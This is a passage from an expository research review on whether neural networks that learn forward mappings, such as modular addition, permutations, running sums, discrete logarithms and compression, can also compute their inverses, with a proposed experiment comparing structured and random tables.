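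This can't be the whole explanation, because frozen addition layers did learn 2a − b, where the order also matters. They needed only 30% of the pairs, while a network trained from scratch needed 40%. Real layers evidently don't treat the two operands alike. The vector for b is already at the position where the network answers, while information about a arrives only through attention, and a new embedding can use that difference.

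Another result makes all the failures hard to interpret. When Furuta and colleagues froze the layers of a subtraction network and trained a new embedding and unembedding, the network failed to relearn subtraction, though it did learn 2a − b when half of all pairs were in the training set. A solution for subtraction exists, since the same layers subtracted with their original embedding and unembedding, but training didn't find it. Addition layers may have failed on subtraction for the same reason. Furuta and colleagues suggest that the algorithms for the two operations differ significantly, but this experiment can't show whether the algorithms differ or training just failed to find a solution.

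### What a subtraction network looks like inside

Their second line of evidence comes from the trained weights. The identities for a difference are

cos(ω(a − b)) = cos(ωa)cos(ωb) + sin(ωa)sin(ωb)

sin(ω(a − b)) = sin(ωa)cos(ωb) − cos(ωa)sin(ωb).

Swapping a and b leaves the cosine unchanged but flips the sign of the sine, so on each circle only the sine distinguishes a − b from b − a. In an addition network, both terms stay the same when a and b are swapped.

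Furuta and colleagues found that the subtraction network's embedding resembles the addition network's, with a few strong frequencies, but the subtraction network's map from hidden neurons to logits has larger cosine than sine parts. When they recalculated each network's loss using only the main frequencies in its logits, the addition network's loss fell from 1.0 × 10⁻⁷ to 5.0 × 10⁻⁸, while the subtraction network's rose from 1.3 × 10⁻⁷ to 0.71.

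Guessing uniformly among the 97 possible answers would give a loss of ln 97 ≈ 4.57, so the main frequencies still provide most of the information about the answer. A network that narrowed every question down to a − b and b − a, and gave the two equal probability, would have a loss of about ln 2 ≈ 0.69. The measured loss may match this value by coincidence, but the match is what we would expect if the main frequencies determined the size of the difference and something else determined its sign. Adding back the part of the logits that no frequency explains reduced the loss to 5 × 10⁻⁶.

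So a network trained only on subtraction doesn't look like an addition network with one sign changed. This is weak evidence against the simplest version of the structural view, because the two networks were trained separately and nothing in either one's training favored a calculation that would make the other operation easy.

### Addition and subtraction in one network

Furuta and colleagues trained one network on addition, subtraction and multiplication together. Thirty percent of the pairs had been enough to generalize on each operation alone, but it was not enough for all three together. With more data, the network generalized on all three, with multiplication last. Its logits had the same frequency pattern for addition and subtraction, and Furuta and colleagues conclude that the two operations can share one internal representation. This supports the claim that the inverse fits into the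 coordinates that addition uses, but the network was trained on subtraction answers throughout.

Joint training has given mixed results elsewhere. In *Spectral Edge Dynamics Reveal Functional Modes of Learning* (2026), networks trained on one operation at a time learned addition, subtraction, multiplication and a² + b² modulo 97 within 5,000 steps each. A single network trained on all but subtraction needed between 17,900 and 30,500 steps. *The Geometry of Multi-Task Grokking* (2026) reports that multiplication consistently generalized before addition, the opposite of the order Furuta and colleagues saw. By contrast, in *Small Models, Smarter Learning* (2025), small transformers learned sums more easily when they were also trained to find maximums and medians. None of these joint networks learned subtraction.

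*Understanding Addition and Subtraction in Transformers* (2024) did combine addition and subtraction, for ordinary numbers of 5 to 13 digits. It copied the weights of an accurate addition model into 14 larger models and trained them on 80% subtraction and 20% addition. Most quickly became accurate at both. Resetting the copied weights to their original values every 100 steps lowered accuracy. Addition weights are thus a good starting point for subtraction but don't work unchanged, which fits the frozen-layer results. The comparison is loose, however, because multi-digit subtraction involves borrowing instead of rotation.

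A different kind of joint training comes closer to testing an operator that has no training examples. He, Doshi and colleagues (2024), in *Learning to grok*, trained transformers on functions of the form ax + by modulo p. Addition is the case a = b = 1, and subtraction is the case a = 1, b = −1. Networks trained on enough of these functions could also compute others that they hadn't been trained on. The smallest network that managed this had two layers, and deeper ones lost the ability with further training. But the prompt contained worked examples of the new function, so a network could infer the rule for subtraction from them without having learned that subtraction undoes addition.

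### The difference hidden in a sum

Chou, Uzdelewicz and colleagues (*Two Speeds of Learning*, 2026) used a trained readout, the most lenient of the tests for an inverse. They froze networks that had learned addition modulo 113 and, using 60% of the pairs, trained a new linear layer on the final activations to output a − b. They did the same for S₅, where the networks had learned σ ∘ τ and the new layer had to output σ ∘ τ⁻¹. On the remaining pairs, the new layer did better with networks that had grokked than with those that hadn't.

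The "non-grokking" networks also generalized. Chou and colleagues had changed the training recipe to remove the long delay before generalization, and in most cases they had also changed the amount of training data. The comparison is therefore between two ways of learning the operation, which weakens the evidence that grokking helps networks learn the inverse. They call the findings preliminary.

For addition there is also a geometric reason why the difference should be readable. Their perceptron adds the embeddings of a and b before doing anything else. If the two embeddings are points on a circle at angles α and β, their sum is

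2cos((α − β)/2) · (cos((α + β)/2), sin((α + β)/2)).

The direction of this vector depends on the sum of the angles, and its length depends on their difference. A network that adds two points on a circle therefore also encodes the distance between them, whether or not the task requires it. The length is the same for a − b and b − a, so the length alone narrows the answer to two candidates.

This may be why the addition perceptron clearly outperformed the addition transformer in the readout test. The architectures differed less for S₅, where the perceptron receives the two embeddings side by side rather than summed. If so, the readout result is partly due to adding the embeddings. It shows that the network retains information about the difference, but not that it can undo an operation.

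### Signs of commutativity, none of an identity

In *Can Neural Networks Learn Small Algebraic Worlds?*, Kvinge, Aguilar and colleagues (2026) tested whether networks learn three properties other than inversion from an operation table: commutativity, the identity element and subgroups. They trained perceptrons and transformers on cyclic groups (modular addition) with between 64 and 512 elements, on the permutation groups S₄, S₅ and S₆, and on dihedral groups (the rotations and reflections of a regular polygon).

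To test for commutativity, Kvinge and colleagues measured how often a network gave the same answer to g ∘ h and h ∘ g, whether or not the answer was right. A perfect network always does, so they compared this rate with the rate for pairs that share an answer for another reason, such as 20 + 30 and 10 + 40. During training on addition modulo 100, agreement fell less and recovered sooner on swapped pairs than on the other pairs. The activations for swapped pairs were also more alike. They consider each sign weak on its own, but think that together the signs point to some notion of commutativity.

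Accuracy on questions containing the identity rose in step with overall accuracy, so there was no sign that the networks learned g ∘ e = g at a distinct point in training. Linear probes could often detect whether both operands belonged to a given subgroup, and they did better on subgroups than on random subsets of the same size. In S₅, this worked for transformers that took more than 100 passes through the data to converge, but not for those that took 20 to 50.

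Kvinge and colleagues propose that a network is likely to encode a property if doing so simplifies its answers to many questions. Commutativity applies to the whole table, while the identity is an operand in only 2n − 1 of the n² cells, or 199 out of 10,000 for addition modulo 100. They didn't test inverses, but the same reasoning suggests that a network is unlikely to encode them, since only n cells, 1% of that table, combine an element with its inverse. Correct answers in those cells wouldn't show that the network had learned inverses, because a network that has learned addition gets them right like any others. A useful test would give the network g and ask for g⁻¹, which forward training never does.

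One of their tests, of whether networks apply the identity rule to new elements, was almost bound to fail. They removed some elements from training altogether and then asked for g ∘ e, where g was a removed element. The input vector for g still had its random starting values. Because g was never the correct answer in training, each step also lowered its score as an answer. A person could copy the unfamiliar symbol from the question, but the network has separate vectors for inputs and answers, and nothing in training links the two for a removed element.

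A similar test of commutativity left one element of the cyclic group out of every training prompt. When a pair included that element, the networks gave the same answer for both orders more often than the 1% expected by chance. But the two prompts for a pair contain the same untrained vector, in different positions, so some agreement would be likely even if the networks had no concept of commutativity.

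The identity result changes if every token gets some training. Chang, Lin and Wu (2024), in *Unraveling Arithmetic in Large Language Models*, trained a GPT-2 model from scratch on sums of six numbers modulo 7, 11 and 13. To test identity, they included a sum of five numbers without 0 in the training data, then checked whether the model gave the same answer with a 0 inserted. Other training sums showed that inserting 0 doesn't change the answer. With enough examples, the model got over 99% of the test cases right, and it did equally well on reordered sums.

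Chang and colleagues repeated this with an invented operation that ignores the order of its inputs and any zeros among them, but otherwise assigns each combination of numbers a random answer. The model learned both properties as well for this operation as for addition. It can't have calculated the answers, so it must have linked each new question to a stored one. This supports the rule-learning view, because it shows a transformer applying an algebraic law to an arbitrary table after seeing the law at work in other cases. Chang and colleagues list inverses among the properties still to be verified.

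### Structured and random tables, forwards only

The most direct evidence on the three views would come from comparing structured and random families with the same training and the same reversed queries. No published study appears to have done this. *Mapping the Solution-Set Structure of Grokking on Latin Squares* (Gu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) comes closest, comparing the two kinds of table, but it uses only forward queries.

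A Latin square is an n × n table of n symbols in which each symbol occurs exactly once in every row and every column. Every group's operation table is a Latin square, but most Latin squares don't come from groups. Gu and colleagues trained networks with one hidden layer and no attention on 30% of the cells in tables of order 97. Ten of the tables were addition tables with rows, columns and symbols renamed at random, and eight were random Latin squares. All 30 runs on the renamed addition tables generalized, with a median accuracy of 100% on the unseen cells. The 24 runs on random squares fitted their training cells but scored below 0.14% on the rest. Guessing would give about 1%, but a network can do worse by repeating symbols that the row or column already contains.

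No better method would have rescued the random squares completely. Gu and colleagues count how many Latin squares there are and how many different sets of answers the visible cells can lead to. If a share α of the n² cells is visible, any method's probability of getting at least a share τ of the rest right, on a square drawn uniformly at random, is at most

(2e²)^(n²) · n^(−τ(1 − α)n²).

For n = 97 and α = 0.3, this is negligible once τ exceeds about 0.85. For commutative groups, they prove a result in the opposite direction. Among the networks that fit the visible cells by a fixed margin, even the worst of those with the smallest weights almost certainly gets nearly all the unseen cells right as the group grows.

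These results confirm the first half of the structural view, that whether a network can fill in a table depends on whether the table follows a rule. Any test of the second half must therefore include all of an arbitrary family's forward cells in training, because a network that can't infer where x goes can't be expected to recover x from its output.

### A matched experiment on 97 tokens

Such a test could use four families, each with 97 operators on the same 97 tokens.

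| Family | Operators | Bits needed to specify it |
|---|---|---|
| Shifts | x → x + k for every k from 0 to 96 | About 1,000 at most |
| Random permutations | 97 independent draws | About 49,000 |
| Random permutations with inverses | 48 draws, their 48 inverses and the identity | About 24,500 |
| Latin-square rows | The rows of a Latin square that isn't a group table | About 35,800 or more |

The third family resembles the shifts only in consisting of 48 pairs of inverses and the identity. If closure under inversion is what helps a network, this family should share the benefit. The fourth family has the shifts' other obvious regularity, that no two operators send the same token to the same place, but lacks their group structure.

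Choosing that fourth table takes some care. *Perfect Combinatorial Structures in Coding Theory and Cryptography* (2026) notes that a Latin square is a group's table if its operation is associative. But a table that isn't associative can still be a rearranged group table. Subtraction modulo 97 isn't associative, since (5 − 3) − 1 and 5 − (3 − 1) differ, yet its table is the addition table with the columns reordered. Using it would also invalidate the experiment, because each of its rows, x → k − x, is its own inverse.

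The quadrangle condition avoids this trap. Take two rows and two columns, and look at the four cells where they cross. In a group table, the symbols in three of those cells determine the fourth, wherever in the table they occur. If the rows are r and s and the columns are c and d, then

s ∘ d = (s ∘ c) ∘ (r ∘ c)⁻¹ ∘ (r ∘ d).

*Partial associativity and rough approximate groups* (2019) also proves the converse, so any Latin square that satisfies the condition is a group table under a suitable labeling of its rows and columns. A square for the fourth family should violate the condition often.

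Each prompt would contain an operator, a marker for the direction and an element. The training set would contain all 9,409 forward questions of a family, plus all 97 inverse questions for each operator in a subset. The network would be tested on the inverse questions for the other operators. Every element would then have trained vectors both as an input and as an answer, and every operator would have appeared in forward questions, which avoids the untrained tokens in the tests by Kvinge and colleagues.

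The share of operators with inverse examples would vary, for example from none to 90%. With none, the inverse marker would have no meaning and the score would serve only as a baseline. If half of the pairs had inverse examples, the network would get 48 × 97 = 4,656 of them, about as many as in the symbolic experiment by Golovneva and colleagues.

In the two families that contain their own inverses, the experimenter has to withhold both operators in an inverse pair. Otherwise, an inverse question about the shift by 92 would have the same answer as a forward question about the shift by 5, and the network could learn from this that the two operators are inverses. The identity can't be a test case because its inverse also leaves every input unchanged.

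If the training set includes every forward cell, a network could memorize the shifts too, and the experiment would compare two memorized tables. A second set of runs on the shifts should therefore leave out some forward cells to check whether the network has found the rule.

### What each view predicts

| Family | The mapping's structure decides | The direction of training decides | A learned reversal rule decides |
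|---|---|---|---|
| Shifts | Success with inverse examples for few operators | Failure, unless the network calculates the answer | Success with inverse examples for enough operators |
| Random permutations | Failure | Failure | Success with enough |
| Random permutations with inverses | Uncertain | Failure | Success with enough |
| Latin-square rows | Failure | Failure | Success with enough |

Two of the views predict success on the shifts, so that result alone would not distinguish between them. They differ in how many inverse examples the network should need. On the structural view, the same reflection works for all 97 operators, so once the circles have formed, inverse examples for a handful of operators should be enough. Testing the network at intervals during training would show whether it answers reversed questions correctly only after learning the forward rule. A general reversal rule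 would not require that order, because it does not depend on the circles.

The random permutations best distinguish the views. Wang and Sun's transformers inverted pairs from arbitrary tables, but they had inverse examples for every relation. Here the networks must invert operators for which they have no inverse examples, so failure would be evidence against their having learned a general notion of "inverse" without contradicting Wang and Sun's result.

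For random permutations with inverses, the structural view supports two predictions. If a network needs structure in the form of a few shared dimensions, it should fail, because these permutations don't have them. If any shorter description is enough, it could succeed, because storing one table for each pair and reading it in both directions takes about half as many bits as storing both tables. Weight decay might push a network towards this solution, but the network would still have to learn from forward questions alone that two operators undo each other, and then connect that fact with the inverse marker. On the direction-of-training view, the network learns to get from y back to x only under the partner's name, so it should fail when a question asks for x using the original operator's name.

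If networks succeeded on the shifts but failed on the random permutations, the cause might be the group structure or just the absence of repeats in the columns. The Latin-square rows help distinguish these explanations because they have no repeats in the columns but lack the group structure.

An experimenter could also vary the amount of structure, although tables of order 97 are poorly suited to this because 97 is prime. At order 64, Gu and colleagues built tables by combining a small group with a small random Latin square, so that each answer has a regular part and an irregular part. With an eight-element group, the median network got 23% of the unseen cells right, and one of six runs exceeded 99%. With a two-element group, networks identified which half of the symbols contained the answer with over 98% accuracy, but their exact answers were no better than guesses. An experimenter could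 score reversed questions about such tables in the same way, once for the regular part of the answer and once for the whole answer.

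## Structured mappings whose inverse is costly

A shift is as easy to undo as to apply, so if a network learns shifts but can't invert them, the difficulty of computing the inverse doesn't explain the failure. Many other bijections have a short rule in one direction but take far more work to invert. Their inverses also have a short rule, which is to try every input until one gives the required output. This takes at most 97 tries with 97 tokens, but can take 2¹⁰⁰ with 100-bit inputs. A network may therefore fail to invert a structured mapping because the inverse takes too much computation, regardless of how it learned the forward rule.

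### Running sums

One bijection on eight-bit strings keeps the first bit and replaces each later bit with the sum, modulo 2, of itself and the original bit before it, so y₁ = x₁ and yₖ = xₖ₋₁ + xₖ for k > 1. The inverse is a running sum modulo 2, xₖ = y₁ + y₂ + … + yₖ. For example, y₁ + y₂ = x₁ + x₁ + x₂ = x₂, because the two copies of x₁ cancel.

| Position | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
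| x | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| y | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Bits of x needed for this bit of y | 1 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Bits of y needed for this bit of x | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 |

The last two rows add up to 15 and 36, the numbers of ones in the matrices for the mapping and its inverse. For n bits, these counts are 2n − 1 and n(n + 1)/2, or 199 and 5,050 for 100 bits.

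The inverse requires less extra work than these counts suggest. Both directions take seven additions, since xₖ = xₖ₋₁ + yₖ. The difference is that the forward additions can all happen at once, while each inverse addition uses the result of the previous one. Regrouping the sums shortens this sequence, but eight bits still need three rounds of two-bit additions.

This matters for any device with a fixed number of layers. *Fine-grained Cryptography* (Degwekar, Vaikuntanathan and Vasudevan) gives the same mapping as an example of a permutation that is easy to compute but hard to invert for circuits of constant depth. The last bit of x is the parity of y, which is 1 if y has an odd number of ones. Constant-depth circuits of AND, OR and NOT gates can't compute parity for long inputs unless they are impractically large.

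Transformers also have a fixed number of layers, but they can do more than such circuits. According to *Lower Bounds for Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in Hard-Attention Transformers* (2025), certain kinds of transformer can express parity, but transformers in practice consistently struggle to learn it on long inputs. In *Why are Sensitive Functions Hard for Transformers?*, Hahn and Rofin (2024) attribute this difficulty to parity's sensitivity, since flipping any single bit changes the answer. A transformer that fits such a function must be at a very sharp minimum of the loss, where tiny changes to the weights spoil the fit, and training rarely reaches one.

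Writing down intermediate results helps. In *A Sharper Picture of Generalization in Transformers*, Lintilhac and Shaikh (2026) derive an upper bound on the error for parity that grows exponentially with input length if the network answers in one pass, but only linearly if it works step by step. This is consistent with the difficulty one-pass networks have in practice, though an upper bound can't prove that they fail.

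The order in which a model writes the answer therefore affects how hard the 8-bit mapping is to invert. A model that writes x from the first bit to the last needs only two bits at each step, the one it has just written and the next bit of y. If it has to start with x₈, it must compute the parity of all eight bits of y at once, after which the other seven bits of x are easy. Eight bits are too few to show this difficulty, though, because a network can memorize all 256 strings.

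Hastad, in *Oneway Permutations in NC0*, found permutations with a much larger gap. The first few output bits are copies of the input bits. Each later output bit is the sum of the input bit at the same position and some function of two earlier input bits, so it depends on at most three bits. Inverting the permutation means recovering the input bits in order. Hastad showed that this process can reproduce any program built from two-input operations, with the program's result as the last recovered bit. An ordinary computer can still invert the permutation quickly, but the inversion is as hard to parallelize as any polynomial-time computation. Under standard conjectures, a transformer with a fixed number of layers can't do it in one pass for long inputs, however well it has learned the forward map.

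### Sparse maps in trained transformers

Papadopoulos, Wenger and Hongler (2024), in *Arrows of Time for Large Language Models*, argue that the 8-bit example is typical of sparse linear maps, whose matrices consist mostly of zeros. The inverse of such a matrix usually has fewer zeros. They checked this on 30 × 30 matrices, starting from the identity matrix and flipping random entries. On average, the inverses had more ones than the original matrices, and the number of ones in the inverses levelled off at about 450, half of all entries, as expected for a random matrix.

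Papadopoulos and colleagues then trained transformers on pairs of 25-bit strings in which a matrix turned x into y, and sparser matrices were easier to learn. To compare directions, they used a 20-bit mapping whose matrix had 26 ones and whose inverse had 30. One network learned to predict y from x, and another read the same data backwards and learned to predict x from y. Both ended up almost perfect, but the backward network took much longer and was stuck for a long time with one bit of the answer missing. This is weak evidence, since two runs on the same kind of task could differ just as much by chance, as they saw in another experiment.

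A follow-up gives somewhat better evidence. A few entries of the learned matrix were flipped, and both networks were trained for another 400 steps. With six flips, the backward network's loss was 0.387 and the forward network's was 0.367. With two flips, the losses were 0.353 and 0.347 respectively, a difference smaller than the error margins.

Each network was trained on the direction it was tested on, so these experiments measure how hard the inverse is to learn, not whether a network trained on the forward map can also compute it. Sahasrabudhe's networks showed a gap between the two directions only when several inputs shared an output, but here the gap appears for bijections. Whether the inverse is the harder direction depends on which map is called forward. If the running sum is the forward map, its inverse is easier to learn.

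### Discrete logarithms

For some mappings, nobody knows a fast way back. Raising 3 to the powers 0 to 5 modulo 7 gives every nonzero number exactly once:

| x | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3ˣ modulo 7 | 1 | 3 | 2 | 6 | 4 | 5 |

The inverse of this bijection is the discrete logarithm. The logarithm of 6 is 3, because 3³ = 27 leaves a remainder of 6 when divided by 7.

Modular exponentiation is fast even for huge exponents, because one can square repeatedly. Modulo 7, 3² is 2 and 3⁴ is 2² = 4, so 3⁵ is 4 × 3 = 12, which reduces to 5. An exponent of 1,000 bits takes fewer than 2,000 multiplications. The best general methods for computing the inverse take about √p steps in a group of p elements, according to *Intractability of Learning the Discrete Logarithm with Gradient-Based Methods* (Takhanov, Tezekbayev and colleagues, 2023), or about 2⁵⁰⁰ steps if p has 1,000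 bits.

Precomputation can reduce the number of steps needed to find a discrete logarithm. For generic algorithms on an n-bit group, *Machine learning with minimal use of quantum computers* (2026) gives about 2^(n/3) steps with precomputation, instead of 2^(n/2) without it. The lower figure only makes sense if storage is also limited, because an algorithm with a complete table of logarithms could look up any answer immediately.

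Faster specialized methods exist for numbers modulo a prime, but they too need much more computation as the prime grows. *A Primer on Ethics in Mathematics* (2026) reports that security researchers in 2015 could prepare a lookup table for a 512-bit prime in a little over a week. They estimated that a 1024-bit prime would take 45 million core-years, where one core-year is a year's work for a single processor core.

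At toy sizes, this difficulty disappears because the complete table is tiny. It has six entries modulo 7 and 112 modulo 113, and the larger table takes about 606 bits to store. If every number has its own token, the network has no digits to calculate with. If exponents and results also use separate tokens, x → 3ˣ has no more structure than an arbitrary table, and neither does a single shift. An experiment can test the difficulty of discrete logarithms only if it writes numbers in digits and uses a table too large to memorize.

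The multiplication network in *The Discrete-Log Clock* shows what such a table looks like inside a transformer. It placed each number on circles according to its logarithm to base 3, mainly at frequencies 2, 8, 47 and 56. At frequency 56, increasing the logarithm by one is half a turn, so this circle records only whether the logarithm is even or odd. None of the training questions had a logarithm as its answer. The network learned all 112 logarithms because they turn multiplication into addition. It stored them in the embedding, which has one vector per number, so this approach can't work for a 1,000-bit prime.

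Takhanov and colleagues prove that, in large groups of prime order, gradient-based training will generally fail to learn even this one bit, whether the logarithm is odd or even. They find that the gradients for different bases of the logarithm are nearly identical, so the gradient contains almost no information about which logarithm the network should learn. The variance of the gradient across bases is at most proportional to (ln p)/√p. This factor is about 0.44 for p = 113 and below 10⁻³⁶ for a 256-bit prime, which is another reason small experiments look easy. In their tests, a dense network with 1,000 neurons per hidden layer succeeded less often as the numbers became longer.

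The tests used addition modulo p, where the discrete logarithm is easy to calculate. With p = 11 and base 2, the logarithm of 3 is the number of 2s that add up to 3 modulo 11. This is 7, because 7 × 2 = 14, which leaves a remainder of 3 when divided by 11. The direct calculation is to multiply 3 by 6, the multiplicative inverse of 2 modulo 11, which gives 18, or 7 modulo 11. A small network can do this calculation, but training doesn't produce one.

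In this group, the forward map multiplies by a constant a, and the inverse multiplies by a⁻¹. As a runs through all nonzero numbers, so does a⁻¹, so the two directions cover the same set of functions. By the theorem, the last bit of the forward answer is therefore just as hard to learn as the last bit of the inverse, so the theorem doesn't show that the inverse is harder than the forward map.

### Exponentiation and factoring

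No published study seems to have trained a transformer to output discrete logarithms. Africa, Kapoor and Sorg (2025), in *Learning Modular Exponentiation with Transformers*, trained four-layer transformers on the forward direction, calculating aᵇ modulo c, with a and b up to a million and c up to 100. Test accuracy was 13% when they drew a and b uniformly for training, but 80% when they drew them log-uniformly, which makes small numbers much more common.

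Accuracy rose in jumps. Between epochs 1,725 and 1,750, it went from 20% to 100% for the moduli 23, 46, 69 and 92, all multiples of 23. Africa and colleagues take this as a sign that the network learned some shared arithmetic structure. That structure may be the cycle length, since the powers of a number repeat every 22 steps for all four moduli, apart from a possible irregular start. A network that learned to reduce the exponent b modulo 22 could use that reduction for all four.

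The study tested only the forward direction, so it provides no evidence about inversion. Powers repeat, so many exponents give the same result and the task is not a bijection in b. The moduli are also small enough that the logarithms for each fit in a short table. *The Discrete-Log Clock* reports 100% accuracy for a two-layer transformer on aᵇ modulo 41, but it also tested only the forward direction, with a modulus small enough for a lookup table to suffice.

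Factoring is a better test of a transformer on an inverse with no known fast method. Papadopoulos and colleagues trained a 24-layer network on 100 million products of two primes below 100,000, with the smaller prime, p, written before the larger, q. Each pair determines its product and vice versa. They trained a second network on the same lines in reverse order, so it had to predict q and then p from the product.

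The forward network had a loss of 4.55 nats on the product, whereas error-free multiplication would give a loss of zero. The backward network had a loss of 8.41 nats on q, compared with 8.98 nats with no information about q, so it extracted less than one bit of information from the product. Given q, its loss on p was only 0.02 nats, which suggests that it had learned to divide the product by q even though it had not learned to factor it.

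These primes are too small for the theoretical difficulty of factoring to matter. There are only 9,592 primes below 100,000, and an ordinary computer can try them all in a fraction of a second. The network had to output q without generating any intermediate steps, so its failure mainly shows that one pass through its 24 layers didn't accomplish what a search would.

### A permutation that the causal mask blocks

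Sometimes the calculation is trivial, but the network can't move the information to the right place. Alur and colleagues proved this for permutations given in the prompt. Their input has 2d positions. The first d contain the rows of a permutation matrix P, and the other d contain the scrambled items. The network has to produce the items in their original order in some d consecutive positions of its internal activations.

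Suppose the original order is A, B, C and the scrambled order is C, A, B. Positions 1 to 3 contain the matrix, and positions 4, 5 and 6 contain C, A and B. The three answers need three consecutive positions, so the latest they can start is position 4. A is the first answer, so it must appear at position 4 or earlier. But A enters the network at position 5, and the causal mask prevents position 4 from receiving anything from position 5.

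The general proof works the same way. Every permutation except the identity moves some item to a later position, so undoing it means moving that item to an earlier one. Adding layers doesn't help, because the mask applies in every layer, and there is no room to write the whole answer at later positions. So whatever its weights, the network gives a wrong answer for some items.

Alur and colleagues left out the multilayer perceptrons, but including them wouldn't help, because they process each position separately. Putting the scrambled items before the matrix doesn't help either.

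In the first layer of the two-layer solution without the mask, each scrambled item attends to its row of the matrix and copies that row as a label for its original place. In the example, C gets the label 3, A gets 1 and B gets 2. In the second layer, position 1 attends to the item with label 1, position 2 to the item with label 2, and so on. With the mask, these positions can't attend to the items, which come later, but blank scratch tokens at the end of the prompt can. The first scratch token attends to A, the second to B and the third to C.

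The experiments matched the theory. With ten items of ten random bits each, the mean squared error was about 2.5 with the mask, 0.00015 without it and 0.00013 with the mask and extra space. A network that answers ½ for every bit gets an error of 2.5. A masked network could do better by writing its answer in the scrambled items' positions, because it could then get right every item that stays in place or moves to a later position. So the team probably read the answer from the first ten positions, where a masked network has no access to the items.

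The theorem is less of an obstacle to inversion than it first appears, because a language model normally writes its answer after the prompt, where every new position can attend to all the earlier ones. The same proof also shows that a masked network can't apply a permutation in the theorem's format, since applying one moves some items to earlier positions too.

### Compression and decompression

Even with the algorithm in the prompt, a model may fail to run it backwards. Maveli, Vergari and Cohen (2026), in *Can LLMs Compress (and Decompress)?*, tested language models on four lossless compression methods. The simplest, run-length encoding, turns "aaab" into "three a's, one b". LZW replaces repeated substrings with numbers, Huffman coding gives frequent symbols shorter codes, and arithmetic coding turns the whole text into a single number between 0 and 1. Each prompt included a program for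 compressing or decompressing, and the model had to predict a result without running the program. In half of the tasks, the program did the opposite of what the task required, and the model had to invert it.

The best model was QwQ-32B, an open reasoning model. Maveli and colleagues fine-tuned it on worked examples of forward execution, with fewer than 100 examples per method. The table shows the percentage of cases before and after fine-tuning in which at least one of five attempts was right:

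| Method | Compress, given compressor | Compress, given decompressor | Decompress, given decompressor | Decompress, given compressor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic coding | 27.6 → 78.6 | 41.6 → 84.6 | 2.3 → 30.8 | 2.9 → 23.1 |
| Huffman | 0 → 0 | 0 → 0 | 7.9 → 35.0 | 11.1 → 50.0 |
| LZW | 18.0 → 87.5 | 18.7 → 87.5 | 12.6 → 62.5 | 15.4 → 62.5 |
| Run-length encoding | 57.6 → 80.0 | 66.8 → 86.0 | 53.2 → 76.5 | 61.2 → 86.0 |

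Fine-tuning raised scores on ordinary compression to between 79% and 88% for three of the methods. When the model had to recover the original text with only the compressor, its scores ranged from 23% for arithmetic coding to 86% for run-length encoding. In their discussion, Maveli and colleagues quote 30.8% and 76.5% as the inverse results for these two methods, but in their table those are the scores for ordinary decompression.

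They conclude that the models learned the surface patterns of the worked examples without learning the structure needed to invert an algorithm. However, the table suggests that the difficulty comes from the procedure itself and not from having to invert a program. With or without the program for the right direction, the model did well at compressing with arithmetic coding and badly at decompressing, while the reverse was true for Huffman coding. These are textbook algorithms, so the model may have recognized them and used what it knew about the opposite direction from pretraining.

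Compression and decompression differ in difficulty. Huffman compression requires the model to count symbols, build a tree and write codes of different lengths, while decompression only requires it to follow codes it already has. For arithmetic coding, scoring may contribute to the gap. A compressed number counts as correct if it is within 0.001 of the true value, and the first few symbols of a text often determine it that closely, whereas decompression has to reproduce every character.

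The figures are also rough. Percentages such as 23.1 and 30.8 correspond to 3 and 4 out of 13, which suggests very small test sets. With more random sampling, these two scores changed to 20% and 15%, reversing their order. None of the 15 models tested had more than about 33 billion parameters, so the results are weak evidence about the strongest current models.

### An inverse of the same form and cost

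A short forward rule therefore doesn't guarantee an easy inverse. Neither does belonging to a group, even though a group contains the inverse of every element. For example, the invertible 8 × 8 matrices of zeros and ones, multiplied modulo 2, form a group that contains both the matrix with 15 ones and its inverse with 36. The shifts are convenient because a shift and its inverse are both rotations on the network's circles, so they have the same form and take the same amount of computation.

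When a mapping's inverse is hard to compute, a network trained only in the forward direction may fail reversed queries because that training didn't teach it the inverse, or because the inverse is too hard for it however it is trained. To tell these apart, an experimenter can train a second network of the same size directly on the inverse. If the second network succeeds with the same answer format, the difficulty of the inverse can't explain why the first one failed.

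## Is the inverse of a memorized table stored but unread, or absent?

If a network has memorized a table but fails a reversed query, the amount of computation needed to invert the table can't explain the failure. When the network answers every forward question correctly, you can find the input that maps to y by running the network on all n inputs and keeping the one whose answer is y, with no training on reversed questions.

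So the weights of such a network always determine the inverse, but it is an open question whether the activations contain x during a single pass that starts from y. On one account they do, and the network just fails to output it. On the other, they contain nothing about x, and a network that answers reversed questions has learned the inverse as a second table. Much of the evidence for the first account involves forward lookups, from x to y.

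### Trying the inputs one by one

The search has to check, for each input, whether y is the network's top answer. Suppose the right input gives y a probability of 0.40, more than it gives any other answer, while another input gives y 0.42 and its own right answer 0.45. Picking the input that gives y the highest probability would then select the wrong one. The two rules agree if every right answer has a probability above one half.

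Language models can carry out this search in writing. In *Improving Latent Generalization Using Test-time Compute*, Chaudhry, Thiagarajan and Lampinen (2026) trained Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash on the fictional celebrities from the original reversal curse experiments. For 60 of the 120 names, the training text always put the name before the description. They then used reinforcement learning to teach the model to reason from the description to the name for 30 of these, and tested it on the other 30.

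In one successful trace, the question described a record-breaking free-diver who swam with the Kraken. At every step, the model did a forward lookup from name to description. It recalled one name after another, recited each person's description, and rejected candidates such as an architect, a hoverboard racer and a novelist. It went through at least 19 names and came back to two it had already rejected.

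Without reasoning, the fine-tuned model failed even with 16 attempts at each question. Reasoning helped, but the success rate on a single attempt was still low, well below that of a model with the facts in its prompt. Its search through the names failed when it recalled a description incorrectly or never generated the right name. Chaudhry and colleagues had included training examples that prompted the model for a random name from the list, so that it could produce the names at all. They conclude that thinking "does not unlock direct knowledge inversion".

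A similar search might explain part of what Calderon and colleagues found in larger models. Without reasoning, GPT-5 recalled 82.9% of its stored facts when the question was direct and 74% when it was reversed. Reasoning cut the gap from nine points to two. Calderon and colleagues think reasoning helps a model find facts it has stored, because it recovered far fewer of the facts the model hadn't stored. But searching through candidates also requires the model to have stored the forward facts, so this pattern fits both explanations.

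### When the answer is among the options

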